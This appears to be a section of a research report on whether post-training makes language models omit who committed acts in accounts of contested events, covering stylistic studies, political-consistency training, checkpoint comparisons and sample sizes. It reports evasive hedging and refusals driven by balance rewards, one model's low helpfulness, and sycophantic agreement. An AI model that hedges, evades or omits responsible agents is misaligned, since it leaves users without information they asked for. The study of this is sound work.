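Answer A no longer has a perfect score, because it says that thirteen civilians "were shot dead" and leaves readers to connect this with the soldiers in the previous sentence.

Acts could have weights too. Answer B omits who apologised in 2010, and this counts as much in the rate as omitting who did the killing would. Readers' blame would probably depend far more on the killings. Causal links could also have weights, with low ones for links that readers make unaided.

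The weights depend on which outcome researchers measure. Leaving out a name may have little effect on blame but a large effect on recall, and someone who uses an assistant to learn history needs to know who did what even if it doesn't change their moral judgment. Researchers should choose the outcome before they see the results, estimate the weights on one set of events and check them on another. They should also publish the unweighted rates, because a construction with no measurable effect on blame can still omit a fact the reader needs.

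Both parties should have the same weights. If each party had its own and most readers already blamed one army for everything, leaving out that army's name would hardly change their answers, so the weight for its missing agents would be close to zero. A model could then repeatedly omit that army with almost no effect on its score, only because of what readers believed beforehand.

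## Comparing a model before and after post-training

An assistant that often leaves out who burned the village may have learned to do so from newspapers during pretraining, or it may have learned this during post-training. To find out which, researchers have to compare the assistant with its base model. A limited search found no study that does this for accounts of contested events. Similar comparisons on ordinary text suggest that post-training changes a model's grammar, though probably not by adding passives.

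### More nominalizations, fewer passives

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and podcast transcripts. They had six models continue the first passage for another 500 words in the same style, then compared the results with the second passage. They counted 66 features from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, including nominalizations and agentless passives.

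GPT-4o used nominalizations 2.1 times as often as the human writers but agentless passives about half as often. It also used 5.3 times as many participial clauses, such as "evading Show's heavy blows" in an account of a fight. The other models included Llama 3 in two sizes, each with and without post-training. The base versions stayed close to human rates, while the post-trained versions, like GPT-4o, used far more nominalizations and participial clauses.

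Each post-trained Llama model began as the base model of the same size, so post-training very probably caused the increase. The evidence about passives is weaker because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4o's base model, and outsiders therefore can't check whether it already used few passives.

The increase in nominalizations is also weaker evidence of missing agents than it seems. Biber's method identifies nominalizations by endings such as "-tion" and "-ness", so it counts "robustness", which involves no agent, and misses "attack" and "massacre". Reinhart and colleagues also kept a text only if all six models produced a usable continuation, which left 8,290 of the 12,000. If the models mostly refused to continue violent passages, the data lack the texts most relevant to this report.

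Other studies using Biber's features have found similar results. Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026), in *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, had seven post-trained models write five kinds of text. When the models wrote news articles from one-sentence summaries of BBC reports, all seven used nominalizations and participial clauses more often than the BBC's journalists. The study left out base models because they tend not to follow instructions.

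*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) included base models, and the base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to human style overall. Most of the models wrote in a less "abstract" style than people do. This result fits GPT-4o's low rate of agentless passives but doesn't confirm it, because such passives are only one of several features that make a text abstract in Biber's sense.

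Milička and colleagues also compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text and one that chats, although both had some post-training. On the two dimensions of style where the effect was clearest, the versions differed mainly in fiction and little in press articles. An average over many kinds of text may therefore exaggerate how much post-training changes factual accounts.

### The claim that AI text favours the passive

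*The Passive Voice in Artificial Intelligence Language* (Startari, 2025), an essay posted to open repositories, argues that language models produce agentless passives on a huge scale, which creates an illusion of objectivity. It reports that sentences such as "It is recommended that further steps be taken" appeared with "high frequency" when models answered policy questions or wrote legal-style instructions and institutional summaries.

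The essay contains no counts and no comparison with people writing the same kinds of document. Committees also write "It is recommended", so a model that imitates a committee will too. GPT-4o might well use few passives in general and many in official memos, but the examples can't show that it uses more of them than an official would. Startari says models learned the style from legal and administrative texts. If so, base models should have the habit too, and post-training would not be the cause.

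Startari (2026), in *Suffering Without Perpetrators*, makes a narrower claim about accounts of Palestine and Iran. Startari accepts that a passive can be accurate, and adds nominalizations and vague causes to the forms that may hide who acted. In one example, "the army bombed the residential block" becomes "damage to residential areas increased amid tensions", which omits the army without using a passive. Startari proposes several measures, including an agent deletion rate and a "Responsibility Loss Index", but the abstract reports no results from them.

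The article suggests several causes, including the compression of text in summaries and developers' safety constraints. These constraints usually come from post-training or from instructions to the finished assistant, so comparing the assistant with its base model would help test whether they are a cause.

### Names and quotations in news writing

An answer can't identify the army without naming or describing it, so a model that avoids names may also omit agents. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues, 2026) had base models from 2023 and newer post-trained models write the opening paragraphs of *New York Times* articles, given the headline and first three words of each. The newer models avoided specifics such as names, dates and measurements, and favoured participial phrases such as "killing all on board". GPT-4o rarely quoted anyone and used fewer verbs such as "said".

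Gude and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o avoids quotations because of post-training meant to stop it from inventing facts. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, however, because the newer models also differ from the older ones in size and training data, and they were prompted differently. The newer models were told to act as professional journalists and write two or three sentences, while the base models continued the text.

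Avoiding names may also have been appropriate, because a model given only a headline and three words usually has to invent any other name or quotation it uses. When someone asks about a well-documented massacre, by contrast, the model may be able to name those responsible without inventing anything. *LLM-Generated Negative News Headlines Dataset* (2025) also reports that model-written headlines contained hardly any proper nouns, but it compared negative headlines by a model with general headlines by people.

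Zamaraeva, Flickinger and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* that *New York Times* writers differed more in grammar from one another than from the older models. A study of contested events that uses human answers as a baseline should therefore have several people write them.

### How post-training could change what an answer omits

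Post-training could teach a model to be vague if the people who compare its answers prefer caution. Suppose a rater must choose between "The army burned the village" and "The village burned during fighting in the area." A rater who doesn't know the history can't tell whether the accusation is true and may choose the second answer because it seems safer. But another rater might prefer the first because it is more informative. We therefore can't predict from the training method alone whether the agent omission rate will rise or fall.

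Rules about political neutrality could have a similar effect. Phan and colleagues describe an evaluation that OpenAI published in 2025, which scores single answers for five techniques of political bias. OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. Since an update in October 2026, the Model Spec has followed five values. A trainer could cite one of them, harm minimization, as a reason not to accuse an army, and another, honesty and transparency, as a reason to say what the army did, so these values alone don't predict how a model will describe a massacre.

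Anthropic has released pairs of requests from opposing sides of political disputes. A model counts as even-handed if it helps both sides when the request is acceptable and declines both when it is not. When Phan and colleagues ran the test, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each scored 90%, while Grok 4.3 scored 53%. Tests like this mostly concern opinions and policies. A model trained not to take sides on abortion might also become reluctant to say who fired on a crowd, but this is speculation.

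Post-training can also strengthen a habit that the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined how models come to agree with a user's stated opinion, and found that the components responsible already existed in the base model. The ten that were strongest after post-training had, on average, more than twice the effect they had in the base model. Selecting components by their strength after post-training exaggerates the increase, which was about a third across the wider group. Similarly, a model could learn to write phrases like "clashes left twelve dead" from newspapers and use them more often after post-training.

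The next table lists the possible causes and the evidence for each.

| Possible cause | Expected change | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Post-training in general | More nominalizations and participial clauses | Tested on general text with Llama 3 |
| Raters who prefer cautious answers | More hedges, fewer named agents | Untested for contested events |
| Instructions to be even-handed | Better balance, less direct answers | Tested on Claude Opus 4.7, but without a separate score for missing agents |
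| Training against invented facts | Fewer names and quotations | Suggested by Gude and colleagues, untested |
| A summary-like style | Fewer agents and causes | Summaries in ReTold-2k rarely lost an agent, but they had an article to work from |

Post-training may also change how a model describes one side of a conflict more than the other. Phan and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 18 models favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump, more strongly after post-training. If post-training can change a model's preference between politicians, it might also change whose killings the model describes plainly.

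### Political Consistency Training

Phan and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on what happens when developers reward balance. They applied their proposed training method, Political Consistency Training, to Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, which was already a post-trained assistant. Their results therefore show the effect of extra post-training, not the difference between an assistant and its base model.

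To measure balance, Phan and colleagues drew up 50 pairs of subjects from opposite sides of American and Western politics, such as labor unions and the Chamber of Commerce. They asked the model to describe each subject as good, as bad, as right and as wrong, with five wordings for each, which made 1,000 pairs of requests. A model judge read both answers in each pair and rated them as showing no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. They averaged these ratings into a percentage they call Sentiment Consistency.

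The judge used their list of 38 techniques in seven categories. One category, "Agency and Causality", includes passives and nominalizations that hide who acted. It also includes blaming one side's failures on personal flaws and the other side's on circumstances, and implying that one event caused another merely because it came first.

Training used about 1,000 prompts of two kinds. Half were requests to say how good or bad something was, and more helpful answers earned higher rewards. The other half consisted of "Tell me about" followed by a topic. For these, a judge compared the model's answer with two prepared answers, one with a subtle left-wing slant and one with a subtle right-wing slant, and gave the highest score to an answer midway between them.

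Sentiment Consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and the helpfulness score rose from 51.6% to 95.1%. GPT-5.5 judged these results, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had judged the answers during training. Three other judges also gave much higher scores for balance after training, but their final scores ranged from 45.2% to 59.8%.

### Why a reward for balance alone produces hedging

Adding "views differ" to descriptions of two opposing politicians is much easier than describing both fully and fairly, and it looks just as balanced. Phan and colleagues say that rewarding balance alone therefore pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides framing.

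Claude 3 Opus, an older model in their tests, is an example of that combination. It scored 48.6% for balance, higher than any other model except the one they trained, but only 24.4% for helpfulness, the lowest of all.

For the "Tell me about" prompts, they therefore multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness. The table shows the results for several kinds of answer.

| Answer | Balance | Helpfulness | Reward |
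| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced and substantive | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Slightly slanted but substantive | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Balanced but evasive | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Strongly slanted but substantive | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Balanced but broken | 4 | 0 | 0 |

An evasive answer earns a third of the full reward, so the reward strongly favors giving a substantive answer. However, an evasive answer still earns more than a strongly slanted one.

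Anthropic's public instructions about even-handedness made Claude Opus 4.7 more balanced but less helpful, so the average of the two scores barely changed, from 51.8% to 51.6%. Many answers that had been fully helpful became only partially helpful. Claude's website adds these instructions to every conversation, but the API doesn't. Two studies of the same model could therefore reach different results if one used the website and the other used the API.

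### What balance scores miss about contested events

The judge gave one score for all 38 techniques, so the improvement from 20.9% to 61.5% could have come entirely from tone or word choice, without the trained model naming agents more often. The training topics were also a poor match for contested events. Phan and colleagues removed regional conflicts that didn't fit the American division between left and right, which excludes most of the world's wars and massacres.

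Their idea of agency also covers more than agent deletion. In one example, GPT-5.5 mostly declines to attack Islam as a whole and attributes harm to "extremist Islamist movements", but it attributes similar harm directly to Christianity. Phan and colleagues count the first answer as making the agent more abstract. The answers do treat the two religions differently, but for a coder recording who did what, a movement is a more specific agent than a religion with nearly two billion followers. A model could treat the religions consistently by blaming Christian movements or by blaming Islam as a whole, but only the first change would make the account more precise.

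A model can also become consistent by omitting the agents on both sides. Suppose a model writes about matched killings by an army and by rebels, and further training changes its agent omission rates as follows. The figures are invented.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent missing, army's killings | 20% | 60% |
| Agent missing, rebels' killings | 50% | 60% |
| Gap between the two | 30 points | 0 points |
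| Average | 35% | 60% |

The bias against the army is gone, but readers now learn less about both sides. A helpfulness judge might not penalize this, because "Forty people were killed in the market, and hundreds fled across the river" is direct and informative even though it omits who killed them. Researchers should therefore publish the omission rate for each side as well as the gap between them. A reward based on reference accounts would avoid the problem, since the model would receive it only for naming the agents on each side whose responsibility is settled. Scoring Qwen3-14B's accounts of matched events before and after Political Consistency Training would show whether its omission rates rose or fell.

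### Choosing the checkpoints

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. Developers don't regularly release the checkpoints between the base model and the finished assistant, as *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) notes. OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists OLMo models in two sizes at four stages:

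- the base model
- the model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example answers
- the model after direct preference optimization, which trains it on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected
- the finished assistant

Measuring the model after each training stage shows when a change appears. If the agent omission rate rises after supervised fine-tuning, the model may have copied the vagueness from the example answers. If it rises only after preference training, the preferred answers are the more likely source.

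The institute also publishes OLMo's training data, so researchers can check this explanation by coding both answers in each pair that concerns a contested event. If the preferred answers omit more agents than rejected answers of the same length, the data reward vagueness. This check doesn't require running OLMo, but the data may contain few questions about massacres.

One model family can't support a conclusion about post-training in general, since each developer uses a different recipe. *Coopshift* (2026) lists three checkpoints for each of seven families, including OLMo 3. If each family were equally likely to move in either direction, all seven would move the same way only 1.6% of the time. At least six would do so 12.5% of the time, so a single exception would make the pattern much less convincing.

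Not all seven would suit this purpose. DeepSeekMath, for example, specialises in mathematics and may have learned little history. Researchers also need to confirm that each checkpoint was trained from the one before it. The fine-tuned SmolLM2 in *Coopshift*'s list has a stated parent that accepts longer texts, but the list uses a different published model as the base.

Most of these models are far smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, and developers train the leading assistants differently. A result from OLMo would show that post-training can change how often a model leaves out who did something, but it would not show that this has happened in Claude or ChatGPT.

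### Prompts that a base model can continue

A base model may continue a question with more questions, so it should be given the beginning of a document to continue. For Bloody Sunday, this could be an encyclopedia heading with the place and date, followed by "On that day,". The opening words shouldn't force a particular construction, the way "Thirteen civilians were" makes a passive almost unavoidable. Using openings from several types of text, such as encyclopedia entries, textbook chapters and news reports, keeps the result from depending on any one of them.

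The post-trained checkpoints should receive the task in three forms.

| Form of the task | Base model | Post-trained checkpoints |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening of a document, as plain text | Yes | Yes |
| The same opening, in the chat format | No | Yes |
| An ordinary question, in the chat format | No | Yes |

In the plain-text form, every checkpoint receives the same words, so any difference must come from training. The other two forms show how much the chat format and the question add. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* also included a condition in which the post-trained model kept its chat format but received the same phrasing as the base model. If the model omits agents only when someone asks an ordinary question, the omission is part of its behaviour as an assistant and won't appear when it continues a document.

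Researchers should also leave out system prompts or use the same one in every chat condition, because the effect of a different prompt can look like the effect of a different model. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 either a short instruction or the long system prompt that ChatGPT used in 2023. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of newer OpenAI models than to its own style with the short instruction.

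A base model doesn't keep to a word limit, so the simplest way to equalise length is to cut every text at the end of the sentence that passes, say, 150 words. Nieth and colleagues did something similar at 400 tokens. In the chat conditions, researchers should also request about 150 words. Otherwise the assistant might write a longer answer and name the army only after the cutoff.

Base models also produce more unusable text. One continuation by a Llama 3 base model in Reinhart and colleagues' data repeated the name "Deborah" 308 times. Before looking at the results, researchers need to set a rule for excluding such texts, and they should apply it to every checkpoint. They should also report how many texts they excluded and how many requests each checkpoint refused. If the assistant refuses to discuss the worst massacres and the base model doesn't, comparing only the remaining answers would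 hide one of the main effects of post-training.

### Separating ignorance from vagueness

A checkpoint may leave the army out of its account of a burned village because it hasn't learned that the army was responsible. A direct question can show whether an assistant has learned this, but a base model may not answer it. Researchers can instead give both checkpoints the unfinished sentence "The people who burned the village were members of" and compare the probabilities that each assigns to "the army" and "the rebels" as the next words.

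Researchers should test each act with several differently worded sentences, because the wording of any one might favour one name. A model that chose at random between two names would pick the right one in at least nine of ten sentences only about 1% of the time. But a model that always prefers "the army" would be right in all ten for every act the army committed. The test should therefore include acts by both parties, and researchers shouldn't conclude that a checkpoint knows who committed them if it gives the same name for all of them.

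Combining this test with the written account gives four possible results for each act.

| | Account identifies the agent | Account omits the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkpoint prefers the right name | Knows and says so | Knows but doesn't say so |
| Checkpoint doesn't prefer the right name | Possibly a lucky guess | Probably doesn't know |

Only the top right cell reveals a habit of vague wording. Researchers can compare the agent omission rate for acts whose agent every checkpoint recognises with the rate for all acts. They need both because small models will recognise mostly famous events, and a model may be vaguer about obscure ones. In the models that *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examined, post-training left the retrieval of answers almost unchanged. This gives some reason to expect that the assistant can still retrieve the facts its base model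 could.

### How many events the comparison needs

The main result is the change in the agent omission rate between the base model and the assistant. To calculate it with an interval, researchers can resample the events:

1. For each event, subtract the base model's omission rate from the assistant's.
2. Average these differences over all the events.
3. Draw the same number of events at random from the original list, allowing repeats, and calculate the average again.
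4. Repeat the third step 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the averages forms the interval.

Each time we draw an event, we include all the answers about it, because ten answers about Bloody Sunday, for example, share whatever is unusual about that event. Nieth and colleagues resampled individual texts, which makes sense in their study because each text had its own prompt.

The next table shows why the number of events matters more than the number of answers. In every row, each checkpoint writes 500 answers. In this example, the effect of post-training varies between events with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and one checkpoint's omission rate varies between answers about the same event with a standard deviation of 30 points. Both standard deviations are invented, so a real study would need to estimate them in a pilot.

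| Events | Answers per event | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 25 | ±9.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | ±6.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | ±5.4 points |
| 250 | 2 | ±4.5 points |

Treating the 500 answers in the second row as if each were about a different event would give a margin of ±4.1 points instead of ±6.7. A change of 5 points would then look statistically significant when it isn't.

With five answers per event, a study needs about 60 events for an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 points, and about 240 events for a change of 5 points. HistoricalMisinfo has 500 events, which is enough, but somebody would have to write a full reference account for each one. Both sample sizes assume perfect coding. The study also needs a separate human-coded sample for every checkpoint to check the judge, which may misread a base model's rambling text more often than an assistant's tidy answer. Correcting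 the judge's errors widens the intervals.

Testing whether post-training favours one side takes many more events than testing for an overall change, because researchers compare the change for one party with the change for the other, and the random variation in both adds up. Under the same assumptions, detecting a 10-point change in the gap between the parties requires about 120 matched pairs, or 240 events. A study of 50 events with ten answers each could detect an overall change of about 10 points, but if those events formed 25 matched pairs, it could reliably detect only changes in the gap of 19 points or more.
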